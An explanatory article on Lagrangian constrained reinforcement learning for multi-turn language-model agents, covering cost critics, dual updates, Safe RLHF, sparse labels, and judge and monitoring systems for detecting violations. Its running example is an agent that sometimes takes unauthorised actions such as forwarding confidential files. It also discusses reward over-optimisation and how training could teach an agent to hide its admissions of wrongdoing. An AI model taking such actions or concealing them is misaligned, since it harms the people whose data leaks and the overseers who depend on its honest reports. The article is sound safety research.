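# Cost critics and Lagrangian training for multi-turn language-model agents

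## What are a cost critic and a Lagrange multiplier, and how do they train a language model?

Constrained reinforcement learning methods train a system to earn as much reward as it can while keeping a separately measured cost under a set limit. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the reward. The system acts, a scoring rule returns a number, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For chatbots, the number often comes from a reward model, a second network trained on people's judgements about which of two replies is better. Training a chatbot with such a model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

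The constrained version comes from control problems, in which a robot might have to finish its task without wearing out its own parts. It uses a cost critic, which is a learned function that predicts the cost still to come from a given point. It also uses a Lagrange multiplier, written λ, which is a number that sets how heavily cost counts against reward. During training, the algorithm raises λ when the system exceeds its cost limit and lowers it when it does not.

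Consider an office agent, a language model with tools for handling email and files. An episode is one complete run on a task, and the transcript is its full record. Each episode lasts 20 turns, or about 10,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. A turn is one block of agent output (reasoning, a message or a tool call) and the response it receives. The agent's reward is 1 if it completes the task and 0 if it fails. Its cost for the episode is 1 if it takes one or more unauthorised actions, such as forwarding a file it had no permission to share, and 0 otherwise. The budget allows a cost of 1 in at most 1% of episodes.

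With a constraint, the developer specifies a violation rate, such as 1%, and the algorithm sets the size of the penalty. If the developer instead subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward for each violation, they would have to choose its size without knowing in advance what violation rate it would produce.

### The problem in symbols

The standard formalism is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and one or more cost functions, each with its own limit. A policy π, here the language model itself, gives the probability of each action in each state. In *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025), the state is the sequence of tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the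 old sequence with the new token on the end. With an agent, the environment also adds text that the model does not choose, such as the contents of an inbox after a tool call.

Write rₜ and cₜ for the reward and the cost at step t. Then

J_R(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ rₜ]  and  J_C(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ cₜ],

where E is the average over the episodes that π produces and γ, the discount factor, is a number up to 1 that shrinks later amounts. The task, as Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, put it, is to find the policy with the highest J_R among those that satisfy J_C ≤ d. The letter d stands for the budget.

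For the office agent, it makes sense to set γ = 1 in the cost. J_C is then the fraction of episodes with a violation, and d = 0.01 means one episode in a hundred. With γ = 0.99 per turn, a cost of 1 recorded on turn 20 would count as only 0.83, and the budget would no longer be a limit on the violation rate. Either way, the constraint applies to an average and doesn't rule out a violation in any particular episode. An agent that commits a violation in one of every 200 episodes satisfies it.

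### How the multiplier enforces the budget

The Lagrangian folds the constraint into the objective:

L(π, λ) = J_R − λ(J_C − d), with λ ≥ 0.

Training looks for the policy that maximises L and the multiplier that minimises it. If a policy is over budget, the bracket is positive and raising λ lowers L without limit, so that policy cannot be the solution. If a policy is under budget, the bracket is negative and any positive λ would increase L, so the minimising choice is λ = 0 and L equals J_R. This is therefore the original problem of finding the highest reward among policies within budget.

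The rule for changing λ follows from one derivative. Only the second term of L contains λ, so

∂L/∂λ = d − J_C.

Minimising means stepping against the derivative. With a step size η this gives λ − η(d − J_C), which is the same as λ + η(J_C − d). Since λ may not go below zero, the full rule, known as the dual update, is

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)).

Suppose λ = 1 and η = 10, and 6 of the office agent's latest 200 episodes contained an unauthorised action. The measured rate is 3% against a budget of 1%, so λ rises to 1 + 10 × (0.03 − 0.01) = 1.2. If the batch had contained no violations, λ would have fallen to 0.9.

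The multiplier λ sets how much a violation counts against a completed task. At λ = 1, an episode that succeeds through an unauthorised action scores 1 − 1 = 0, the same as one that fails without a violation. At λ = 1.2 it scores −0.2, so failing without a violation is better. When λ is below 1, an agent that could finish a task only by taking an unauthorised action would gain from taking it.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, analyse single replies in a version of the problem that also penalises the model for drifting from its starting point. They prove that the average cost of the best possible policy for each λ never rises as λ rises, so a simple binary search can find the right value. If λ is above zero at the solution, the expected cost equals the budget exactly, and λ is what economists call the shadow price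 of harm. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the algorithm improves the policy only part of the way before λ changes again, and Stooke and colleagues report runs in which the cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout.

If λ never changes, the method becomes an ordinary penalty. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives its reward from a Lagrangian but holds the multipliers constant, and it classes the result as reward shaping because it doesn't solve a constrained program. Both methods use the formula r − λc, but only Lagrangian training has a dual update, which ties λ to a measured rate.

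### One iteration of PPO-Lagrangian

PPO-Lagrangian combines the dual update with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method. Policy-gradient methods adjust the model's weights to make better-than-expected actions more probable. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) credits PPO-Lagrangian to Ray and colleagues' 2019 work on safe exploration. One iteration for the office agent runs as follows.

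The current model works through a batch of tasks, and the training system saves the transcripts. Each episode then receives a reward, based on whether the task was completed, and a cost label. The label is a number that a cost model assigns to behaviour that has already happened.

Next the algorithm fits two critics. From the transcript up to a given point, the reward critic V_R learns to predict reward and the cost critic V_C learns to predict cost. The cost critic is different from the cost model, though both may be language models that output a single number. The cost model labels a finished stretch of behaviour, and the cost critic is trained to predict that label before the stretch is finished. If the label arrives at the end of the office agent's episode, a perfect cost critic would output, at each point along the way, the probability that the episode will end with a cost of 1. Because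 the critic is trained only on the cost model's labels, it also learns the cost model's errors.

The forecasts make it possible to score individual actions. An advantage is how much better or worse an action turned out than expected, and a cost advantage is the same quantity for cost. Say the cost critic's forecast stands at 0.02 before turn 7. On that turn the agent opens a payroll folder that has nothing to do with its task, and the forecast rises to 0.30. No cost has yet arrived, but the turn has raised expected cost by 0.28. In general the surprise at step t is

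δₜ = cₜ + γV_C(sₜ₊₁) − V_C(sₜ),

where sₜ is the state at step t. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) adds up this surprise and all later ones, with weights that shrink by a factor γκ at each step:

A_C(t) = δₜ + (γκ)δₜ₊₁ + (γκ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The literature usually writes κ as λ too, but it is unrelated to the multiplier. With κ = 0, the advantage of turn 7 is 0.28, and its accuracy depends entirely on the critic. With κ = 1 and γ = 1, the intermediate forecasts cancel, so the advantage is the final cost minus the forecast before the turn. That is 0.98 if the episode ends in a violation and −0.02 if it does not. This estimate depends less on the critic and more on chance in the other turns. Intermediate values of κ trade error from the critic against this randomness. *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for the safe reinforcement learning library OmniSafe, lists separate discount and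 GAE settings for reward and cost, so a developer can choose differently for each.

The algorithm combines the two advantages as A_R − λA_C. Suppose opening the payroll folder also helped a little with the task, so that A_R = 0.10. With λ = 1.2 and a cost advantage of 0.28, the total is 0.10 − 0.336 = −0.236, and the update makes this action less likely in similar situations. With λ = 0.2, the total would be +0.044, and the update would make the action more likely.

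PPO limits how much these numbers can change the model in one update. It compares each action's probability under the new weights with its probability under the old ones. Once that ratio has moved a set distance from 1 in the direction the advantage favours, the action stops contributing to the gradient. Many implementations also divide the combined objective by 1 + λ, so that a large multiplier shifts the balance between reward and cost without making the whole update larger. At λ = 1.2, the reward has a weight of 0.45 and the cost 0.55.

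The dual update comes last. It uses the costs measured on the batch rather than the critic's forecasts, which are poor early in training and can move λ in the wrong direction. The order of the steps seems to matter little. The OmniSafe page describes the multiplier update as coming after the policy update, but its list of functions puts it before. The page also leaves d out of its Lagrangian. This makes no difference to the policy, since λd does not depend on what the agent does. The rule for updating λ does need d, and the page includes it there.

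Some recent work trains models without critics. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) runs the model several times on the same task and compares each episode's score with the group's, usually by subtracting the group's mean score and dividing by its standard deviation. Every token in an episode then receives the same advantage. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) adds Lagrange multipliers to GRPO.

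### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) brought the method to language models, in experiments on single chatbot replies. The researchers say they were the first to combine safe reinforcement learning with RLHF. They argue that because a refusal can be harmless but useless, a crowdworker who must give one overall preference has to weigh harmlessness against helpfulness, with no record of how. They therefore had workers mark each reply as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm, then rank replies once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Agreement between workers was 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when they gave a single preference.

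The team trained a reward model and a separate cost model on these data. The cost model's training loss has one term that pushes the more harmful of two replies to a higher score and another that pushes harmful replies above zero and harmless ones below it. Without the second term, the scores would only rank replies against each other, and the dual update would have no fixed reference point for setting a budget. On test data, the cost model put replies on the correct side of zero 95.62% of the time in the first round of training and about 85% in the next two.

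Dai and colleagues wanted every reply to every prompt to have a cost of at most zero. They judged this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead, to 0 in the first round and −3 in the second and third. This is a different kind of budget from the office agent's 1%. If ninety replies have a cost of −5 and ten have a cost of +10, the average is −3.5, which is within budget even though one reply in ten is harmful. They put the label on the last token of the reply, used GAE to compute both advantages, and adjusted the multiplier using a moving average of cost. They updated the logarithm of λ, which keeps λ above zero.

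The starting model was Alpaca-7B, a small open chatbot. After three rounds, the share of replies that crowdworkers flagged as harmful on the team's evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also preferred the final model, with gains of 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness on the Elo scale, the rating system from chess. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 245 and 268 points, respectively.

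These effects are large, but we can't attribute all of them to the multiplier, because every round also brought fresh preference data, and from the second round the researchers added prompts they had written to break the latest model. A comparison with seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100 gives more direct evidence. Weights of 5 and above, or of 0.5 and below, sacrificed one goal for the other, and weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than the adaptive multiplier, with GPT-4 as the judge. The quality of the cost signal also mattered. Harmlessness improved much less when the researchers replaced their cost model with the raw output of a safety classifier.

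### Constraints against over-optimisation

In the same month, *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) used the same method for another purpose. A reward model only approximates human judgement, so past a certain score, further gains make the text worse. For example, a chatbot may learn that long answers rate well and become verbose. The paper called this score the proxy point and used constraints to keep each reward model's score there.

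Moskovitz and colleagues ran a small test in which GPT-2, already an old model, had to produce the next line of everyday dialogues. Two automatic scores served as reward models, one for overlap with a reference reply and one for matching its intent. An average of other automatic text metrics stood in for human ratings. They first located the proxy points by training models too far and noting where this average began to fall. The points shifted when they considered both scores together, because the scores are correlated. Then they trained with a learned multiplier for each score. The two best variants trained the model to stay close to its original behaviour while keeping each score either at or above its proxy point, in one variant, or exactly at it, in the other. Both beat standard PPO over five random seeds, with the same number of tuning runs for each method. Thresholds 10% higher or lower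 gave worse results.

A third variant, which kept maximising the combined reward while capping each component, did less well, and the team attributed this to instability. Its form is the closest of the three to a cost budget, but its objective pushes directly against its limits, which need not be true of an agent whose tasks can mostly be done within its limits. A smaller finding that applies more clearly to agents is that the team got better results when they measured constraint violation from the rewards actually collected in the rest of the episode, because the critic's early estimates were unreliable. The experiment was not designed to prevent harm, so it supports learned multipliers as a way to hold a quantity near a target but doesn't show whether they make a model safe.

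### What has followed, and what long episodes add

Much of the later work still deals with single replies but changes part of the scheme. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends it to models that handle images as well as text, still alternating between updates to the model and the multiplier. Other methods replace the constraint on average cost. Chittepu and colleagues list HC-RLHF, which requires a guarantee that holds with high confidence, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs. They also list SafeDPO, which pursues the same goal through supervised learning. Their own method doesn't change the language model's weights. It finds λ on a small set of prompts, then uses r − λc to choose among several finished replies. In their tests, this came close to methods that retrain the model. Interpreting λ in terms of expected cost is exact only when the score applies to complete replies. For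 methods that steer token by token, they call this interpretation a heuristic.

Researchers also disagree about whether to keep the multiplier. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty, while *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) keeps the multiplier and aims to prove that training converges. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) re-implements Moskovitz's approach, replacing the rule-based scores with a reward model built on a language model.

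Safe RLHF capped its text at 512 tokens, treated one reply as the whole episode, and left multi-turn conversation to future work. The office agent's episode is about twenty times as long, and other people's text enters it at every tool call. The cost critic has to learn to forecast cost at every point in the episode from one label at the end, and the cost model has to find what may be a single bad action in a long transcript. Training also requires credit assignment, which means working out which turn caused the recorded cost, and a choice of whether to apply the budget and the multiplier to the episode or to each turn. With a budget of 1%, the dual update also has only a handful of violations per batch to use. Few researchers have yet published experiments testing any of this on agents with tools.

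## What can be learned from one cost label at the end of a long episode?

Suppose the office agent is exactly at its budget, taking an unauthorised action in 1% of episodes, and each training update uses a batch of 512 episodes. A batch takes roughly 5 million tokens to produce and will contain about five episodes with a violation. The labels show which episodes these are, but not where in the episode the violation occurred. A label for an event this rare carries 0.08 bits of information on average, compared with 1 bit for a label that is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

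### The arithmetic of a 1% violation rate

The number of violations also varies by chance. The standard error of a measured rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true rate and n is the number of episodes. With p = 0.01 and n = 512, it is 0.44 percentage points, nearly half the budget. About one batch in nine will contain two or fewer violations, and about one in seven will contain eight or more. With the step size of 10 from the earlier example, two violations lower λ by 0.06 and eight raise it by 0.06, although the agent's behaviour is the same. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 points would take about 9,900 episodes, or 99 million tokens, per update.

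Rarer failures need far more samples. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a failure with a probability of 1 in 100,000 may require around a million plain samples to measure reliably. With fewer samples, most estimates are zero and the rest are much too high. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes this pattern of severe under- and overestimation.

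GRPO has no critic and compares episodes within a group, so it gets no cost signal from most of the batch. The chance that a group of eight contains no violation is 0.99⁸, or about 92%. Every episode in such a group has the same cost, so subtracting the group's mean leaves a cost advantage of zero. This happens in about 59 of the batch's 64 groups, and the other five usually contain one violation each. In a group with one violation, dividing by the standard deviation gives the violating episode a cost advantage of about 2.6, and all of its 10,000 or so tokens share that value.

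A cost critic can have a low error without learning what leads to violations. If 1% of episodes end in a violation, a critic that always predicts 0.01 has a mean squared error of 0.01 × 0.99² + 0.99 × 0.01² = 0.0099. Suppose that the agent opens the payroll folder in 2% of episodes, and that half of these, and no others, end in a violation. A critic that had learned this would predict 0.5 once the folder was open and 0 otherwise. Its error on the turns that follow would be 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005, an improvement of just 0.0049, and only about ten episodes in the batch contain the evidence. If the agent completes half its tasks, a constant prediction of reward has an error of 0.25, so the reward error can easily dominate training when the two critics share a network. Until the cost critic improves, its predictions barely change from turn to turn and give little help in tracing a violation to a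 particular turn.

### Recording the cost when a rule breaks

One remedy is to record the cost when the violation happens. A program attached to the office agent's email tool could check each outgoing file against a permissions list and assign a cost of 1 to the turn when a forbidden file goes out. The critic no longer has to connect a label on turn 20 with an action on turn 7. But violations are just as rare as before, so the batch still contains about five, and 92% of groups contain none.

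A monitor that emits a cost at every breach also changes what the budget limits, because J_C becomes the average number of breaches per episode instead of the share of episodes with a breach. An agent that sends three forbidden files in one episode and none in the next 299 averages 0.01 breaches, so it is exactly at the budget with a violation rate of only 0.33%. The share of episodes with a breach can never exceed the average number of breaches, so this budget is at least as strict as the old one. Counting only the first breach in each episode restores the original meaning. Either way, the constraint covers only what the program can check, so the cost is zero if the agent sends a plainly confidential file that is on the permitted list.

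*Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) develops a general version of this idea called PPO-LTL. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for rules about the order of events, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". An office rule might be that the agent sends no external email until a manager approves it. Software compiles each rule into an automaton, which moves between a fixed set of states as events occur. For this rule, the automaton would start in a "not approved" state and move to "approved" when the manager approves the email. If the agent sent the email first, the automaton would move to "violated" and emit a cost, whose size the developer sets for each rule. PPO-LTL adds up the costs at each step and uses the total in ordinary Lagrangian training.

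The agent needs to know which state the automaton is in, because the same email is allowed after approval and forbidden before it. Zhang and colleagues therefore add this state to the agent's observations. A language model may not need this addition if its transcript, which includes the approval, still fits in its context.

Rules containing "eventually" fit the scheme less well. An agent that has not yet filed a report can still file it later, so no single step breaks the rule. PPO-LTL keeps assigning a cost until the agent meets the condition, so the constraint partly limits delay. Because the costs are weighted, an average cost of 0.01 no longer corresponds to a violation rate. If all the rules share one limit, as they do in the paper's formal analysis, an agent can offset a serious breach by avoiding several minor ones. The paper's training algorithm avoids this by giving each rule its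 own limit and multiplier.

Zhang and colleagues tested PPO-LTL in a driving simulator, CARLA, and a robot navigation task, ZonesEnv, with three random seeds each. In CARLA, the stricter of two PPO-LTL versions had a collision rate of 0.143, compared with 0.262 for unconstrained PPO and 0.233 for PPO-Lagrangian. The spread across seeds was about 0.1 for each method, so the differences are uncertain. The same results list a collision count of 154 for this version and 8 for unconstrained PPO, which points the other way. In ZonesEnv, the two versions hit walls at rates of 4.3% and 4.7%, slightly above unconstrained PPO's 3.7%. The experiments show that temporal rules can supply costs for Lagrangian training, but they don't measure how much the earlier timing helps, because no comparison keeps the rules fixed and moves the cost from the step to the end of the episode.

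### Learning step costs from episode labels

For many violations, nobody can write a rule precise enough for a program to check. Return decomposition tries to recover step costs from the episode totals instead. A model assigns a number ĉ(sₜ, aₜ) to each step, and training minimises

(C − Σₜ ĉ(sₜ, aₜ))²,

where C is the recorded cost of the whole episode. Steps that appear mainly in costly episodes end up with high numbers, and steps that appear equally often in both kinds end up near zero. The learned step costs then replace the single label in the constraint.

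Many ways of dividing an episode's cost among its steps give the same total. Suppose every violating episode contains a message in which the agent forwards a payroll file, followed by one in which it admits the mistake, and no other episode contains either. A model that assigns a cost of 1 to the forwarding fits the labels perfectly, but so does one that assigns the whole cost to the admission. Training on the second model's step costs would teach the agent to stop admitting its violations. Telling the two models apart would require extra information, such as episodes in which the agent admits to something harmless.

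Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Text to Trajectory*, apply the idea to rules in plain language, such as "After you touch lava, don't step on grass". Their system, the Trajectory-level Textual Constraints Translator (TTCT), uses one network to encode the rule and another to encode everything the agent has done so far. Training makes the two encodings similar when the agent has broken the rule, so the system treats high similarity as a violation and assigns a cost of 1. A second component assigns a smaller cost to each earlier step, weighted by the step's similarity to the rule. Training pushes the sum of these smaller costs towards a total that the system predicts from the rule's text.

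The experiments used a grid world and a simulated robot, with more than 200 rules. Three constrained algorithms, including PPO-Lagrangian, trained agents on either TTCT's costs or the true cost. Agents trained on TTCT's costs broke the rules up to four times less often than those trained on the true cost, at similar reward. Without the component that assigns costs to earlier steps, the results were roughly the same as with the true cost. The advantage therefore seems to come from warning the agent before it breaks a rule.

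Two features of the design limit how far this applies to the office agent. First, Dong and colleagues ended each episode at the moment of the violation, so the label also showed when the violation happened, and part of the training loss relies on that timing. The office agent keeps working after it forwards a file, so a label at the end of its episode would not give the time of the violation. Second, the loss for the step costs penalises only the difference between their sum and the predicted total, and no term ties that total to the recorded cost of 1. An episode with no violation can still accumulate cost, so a budget of 0.01 on TTCT's output would not limit the violation rate to 1%.

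In the blunter approach of *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024), an evaluator marks a segment of an episode as unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe step. Modelling the probability that a long segment is safe as a product of step probabilities makes training unstable, because the product shrinks towards zero. The method therefore copies each segment's label to all its steps and trains a classifier on the labelled steps. Steps that occur more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones receive a cost of 1, and all others receive 0.

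The copied labels mark many safe steps as unsafe, but they never mark an unsafe step as safe. With enough data, the inferred cost is therefore never lower than the true cost, and Chirra and colleagues prove that a policy within budget on the inferred cost is also within budget on the true cost. The drawback is excess caution. In the example above, the classifier would mark both the forwarding and the admission as unsafe.

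In seven of the 11 benchmark tasks, each label covered a whole episode. On one of these, a simulated walking robot with a speed limit, the method had a return (total reward) of 2,783, compared with 2,947 for the best PPO-Lagrangian run with the true cost, and both runs broke the limit on fewer than 0.2% of steps. On a driving task where the classifier overestimated cost more, the return was 9.4, compared with 14.3. In the other four tasks, the agent touched small obstacles only briefly, and the evaluator labelled each step separately because longer segments were too coarse. A single forbidden email in a 20-turn episode is much more like these brief contacts than like breaking a speed limit. A script using the true cost supplied all the labels, so the results don't include human error.

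A more recent method reduces the problem by labelling unfinished episodes. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) trains a model that gives each step a factor qₜ between 0 and 1. The product of the factors up to step t is the estimated probability that the episode is still free of violations. Each step costs −ln qₜ, so the episode's total cost is −ln of this probability at the final step. Requiring 99% of episodes to be free of violations gives a budget of −ln 0.99, or about 0.01.

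This budget is considerably stricter than the office agent's, although the two look similar. If the model gives an episode a 0.1% chance of being acceptable, the episode's cost is 6.9, so an average cost of 0.01 allows such episodes only about 0.15% of the time. Low and colleagues show that meeting this budget is enough to meet the original requirement as long as the model's estimates are accurate, so the error is again on the side of caution.

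They tested labels that arrive only at the end of an episode. With 5,000 labelled episodes, two of four simulated robot tasks finished above their cost limit of 25, at 50.8 and 26.6. With a label every 20 steps, all four stayed below the limit with 1,000 labelled episodes, although each episode then supplied many labels. The equivalent for the office agent would be to label the transcript so far after turns 5, 10, 15 and 20, which would place the first violation within five turns. How much this helps depends on the labels being right. On another task, flipping 5% of the labels raised the cost from 18.0 to 33.9.

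All these methods work by comparing similar steps across many episodes. Simulated robots pass through similar positions thousands of times, but an office agent may read different emails in every episode. A pretrained language model might generalise between different emails that pose the same risk, but none of these experiments tests that.

### Running risky tasks more often

Better timing doesn't produce any more violations to learn from. A developer can get more by choosing tasks that provoke them. Suppose half the batch consists of adversarial tasks, in which an incoming email tries to trick the agent into forwarding files. The agent commits a violation in 5% of these and in 0.1% of ordinary tasks. The rate in the batch is

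0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 0.1% = 2.55%,

or about 13 violations in 512 episodes. If only 1% of tasks in deployment are adversarial, the rate there is

0.01 × 5% + 0.99 × 0.1% ≈ 0.15%.

A dual update based on the raw batch rate would raise λ, because 2.55% is above the 1% budget. The agent would become more cautious and do its work somewhat less well, even though its violation rate in deployment was already well within budget. To correct this, the training system can multiply each episode's cost by the task type's share in deployment divided by its share in the batch. The weight is 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 for adversarial tasks and 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 for ordinary ones. The weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the deployment rate.

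The weighted estimate is unbiased, but in this example its standard error is 0.20 points, slightly worse than the 0.17 points that 512 episodes from the deployment mix would give. Two-thirds of violations in deployment come from ordinary tasks, and the new batch contains only half as many ordinary tasks. A single violation in one of them moves the estimate by 0.39 points. Oversampling therefore gives the critic many more examples of danger but doesn't improve the estimate used in the dual update. The weights also depend on a guess about the share of adversarial tasks in deployment. If that share turned out to be 5%, the true violation rate would be 0.35%. Separate budgets for the two types of task would avoid the guess, but the developer would then be promising a limit for each type rather than an overall rate.

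If the developer selects the extra episodes after they finish because they contain violations, the critic will overestimate the chance of a violation unless the training system corrects for the selection. Choosing tasks before they run avoids this bias if the critic takes the task as input, because the chance of a violation given the transcript so far stays the same.

The same weighting works inside an episode. Liu and colleagues generate many responses to one prompt in parallel and pause them at intervals. They group the partial responses by signs of risk in the model's internal activations, then copy those in sparse groups and drop some from crowded ones. Each group's total weight stays the same, so if two partial responses become 20, each copy counts for a tenth as much. The method estimates a probability for a fixed prompt and does not train the model. The estimate is unbiased whatever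 the grouping, although a poor grouping makes it noisier. With the office agent, the system would also have to copy the mailbox and files at each pause, so that each copy of the transcript had its own environment.

Algorithms that store past experience can replay costly steps more often. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, tried this in simulated robot navigation, drawing a quarter of each training minibatch from the 10% of stored steps with the highest cost. In a task crowded with hazards, stronger penalties drove the return towards zero before the worst episodes came within budget. This may be because the hazards lay where the robot had to go. More examples of danger would then help little, because the training data contained few episodes that were both safe and successful.

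### Graded and near-miss costs

The last remedy is to give partial costs for behaviour that falls short of a violation. The office agent might receive a cost of 0.1 for opening a payroll folder without a reason and 1 for forwarding its contents. If 10% of episodes contain a near miss like the first, the batch has about 51 of them, and 43% of groups of eight have no near miss, compared with 92% that have no violation.

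However, the budget is then no longer a limit on the violation rate alone. With near misses in 10% of episodes and violations in 1%, the average cost is 0.02, twice the budget, even though the violation rate is what the developer wanted. If the agent brings the average down to 0.01, it may have eliminated all the violations and kept all the near misses, or the reverse. The developer can avoid this by giving near misses a separate cost, with its own budget and multiplier, and keeping the 1% limit for violations only.

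Another option is to subtract the partial cost at the end of the episode. The agent receives 0.1 when it opens the folder and −0.1 at the end, so the total is 0 without a violation and 1 with one. The budget keeps its meaning, and the critic gets an early signal. The dual update doesn't benefit, because its measurement still depends on about five violations. The advantages used in the policy update also have to cover enough future steps to include the −0.1, or the agent will treat the near miss as a permanent cost.

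TTCT gives some evidence that assigning costs to risky steps helps, since its agents did better with those costs than with the true cost alone. Deciding how large those costs should be is harder. Low and colleagues suggest graded labels for future work, while Zhang and colleagues set the weights of their rules by hand.

Graded costs also share the weakness of Safe RLHF's budget, since an average within the limit can include a minority of very bad episodes. Tetteh and Fleming measured the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes for five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks, and it was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget of 25. Only one policy met the budget on average. Its average cost was 19, but its worst 10% of episodes averaged 139, and it did little of its task. Directly constraining the worst episodes failed on the navigation tasks with dense hazards. Several methods, including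 ordinary Lagrangian training with a lower internal budget, succeeded on two simulated running and hopping tasks, where safe episodes with high returns were common.

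## Can a model judge whether a long transcript contains a violation?

The office agent's permission to forward a file may depend on what its manager wrote ten turns earlier, which a permissions list won't record. In such cases the cost label has to come from something that can read the transcript, usually a second language model called a judge. The judge serves as the cost model and gives each episode a cost of 0 or 1. Published judges do this fairly well on short transcripts, but their false-alarm rate alone can be many times a 1% budget.

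### Four ways to produce the label

The simplest method is to give the judge the whole transcript and ask whether any turn contains a violation. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes a family of small judges that work this way. An episode counts as unsafe if at least one step is unsafe, as with the office agent's cost. A judge that reads everything can connect the forwarded file with the manager's earlier message, but it may have to notice 50 important tokens among 10,000.

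A judge can instead score each turn separately, and the episode takes the highest score. Each reading is short, but false alarms accumulate. If the judge wrongly flags 0.2% of harmless turns and its errors are independent, the share of clean episodes with at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.998²⁰ = 3.9% over 20 turns, and 1 − 0.998²⁰⁰ = 33% over 200 turns.

To keep the rate at 0.1% over 20 turns, the judge could wrongly flag only one harmless turn in 20,000. Errors probably cluster, because a judge that misreads one harmless email is likely to misread similar ones, so the total may grow more slowly than this calculation assumes. Scoring turns separately also misses violations that no single turn reveals. For example, the agent might copy a payroll file into a project folder on turn 6 and share the folder with a contractor on turn 15. Showing the judge all the earlier turns each time would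 solve this, but it would then have to reread the transcript so far at each of the 20 turns.

Another approach is to summarise segments of the transcript and judge the summaries. *TRACE* (2026) compresses long transcripts before assessing their safety. Compression saves computing power and helps when an episode is too long for the judge's context, but the summary has to keep details whose importance may only become clear later. For example, "Sent the budget to Alex" omits a necessary detail if there are two people called Alex and one works for a competitor. In one of *TRACE*'s tests, which uses texts of more than 8,000 words, a second model rates each paragraph for its relevance to a given safety keyword. The office agent's summariser would have no such keyword to guide it.

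The last method compares the state of the environment before and after the episode. The training system records sent emails, file permissions and folder contents, and a program or a model examines what changed. The length of the transcript hardly matters, and nothing the agent writes can hide a changed permission. But the comparison can miss the reading of a confidential file, and it misses a folder that was shared and then unshared before the episode ended. It also doesn't show whether anyone approved the changes, so the judge still needs part of the transcript. This method is easiest in a simulator, where the training system can inspect everything. AgentDoG trained agents in small finite-state simulators, but it used the simulators' rules only to score task completion and left safety to the judge.

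Developers can combine these methods. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a monitoring system in which classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the full sequence of events. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the inference compute it monitors. The system is meant to alert staff and stop dangerous runs, but the same design could produce cost labels. Suppose a fast check flags 95% of violating episodes and 3.9% of clean ones, and a slower judge confirms 95% of the violations it receives and 5% of the false alarms. Together they catch about 90% of violations and wrongly flag about 0.2% of clean episodes.

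### Accuracy on long transcripts

*ATBench* (2026) tests whether judges can recognise unsafe behaviour in 1,000 finished transcripts of agents using tools, of which 503 are safe and 497 unsafe. The transcripts average nine turns and about 4,000 tokens, less than half the length of the office agent's episodes. The table compares judges' accuracy on this test and on R-Judge, an older benchmark. *AgentDoG 1.5* reports each judge's precision (the share of its flags that are correct) and sensitivity (the share of unsafe transcripts it flags). The false-positive rate (the share of safe transcripts the judge flags) follows from those two numbers and the counts of safe and unsafe transcripts.

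| Judge | R-Judge accuracy | ATBench accuracy | ATBench sensitivity | ATBench false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, before safety training | 81.0% | 45.9% | 20.7% | 29% |
| AgentDoG 1.5-4B | 92.2% | 72.4% | 80.3% | 35% |
| AgentDoG 1.5-4B-U | 90.4% | 78.4% | 75.7% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.3% | 73.7% | 87.1% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.3% | 75.5% | 73.8% | 23% |

Training on about 1,000 selected examples made a 4-billion-parameter model about as accurate a judge as GPT-5.4, but every judge in the table was much less accurate on ATBench than on R-Judge. The U version, which learned to diagnose the type of risk as well as detect it, had fewer false alarms and the highest accuracy on ATBench.

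These false-positive rates probably overstate what would happen in an ordinary office. ATBench's safe transcripts are built around risks that the agent handles correctly, for example by refusing a malicious instruction, which makes them easy to mistake for violations. Even so, the rates are far too high for detecting rare violations. If 1% of episodes contained a violation and AgentDoG 1.5-4B had the same error rates as on ATBench, only about 2% of the episodes it flagged would actually contain one. Judges are also poor at classifying failures. A version of AgentDoG trained for diagnosis identified the right type in only 27.5% of unsafe transcripts. This is a problem for a constraint that should count only one kind of violation, such as unauthorised actions.

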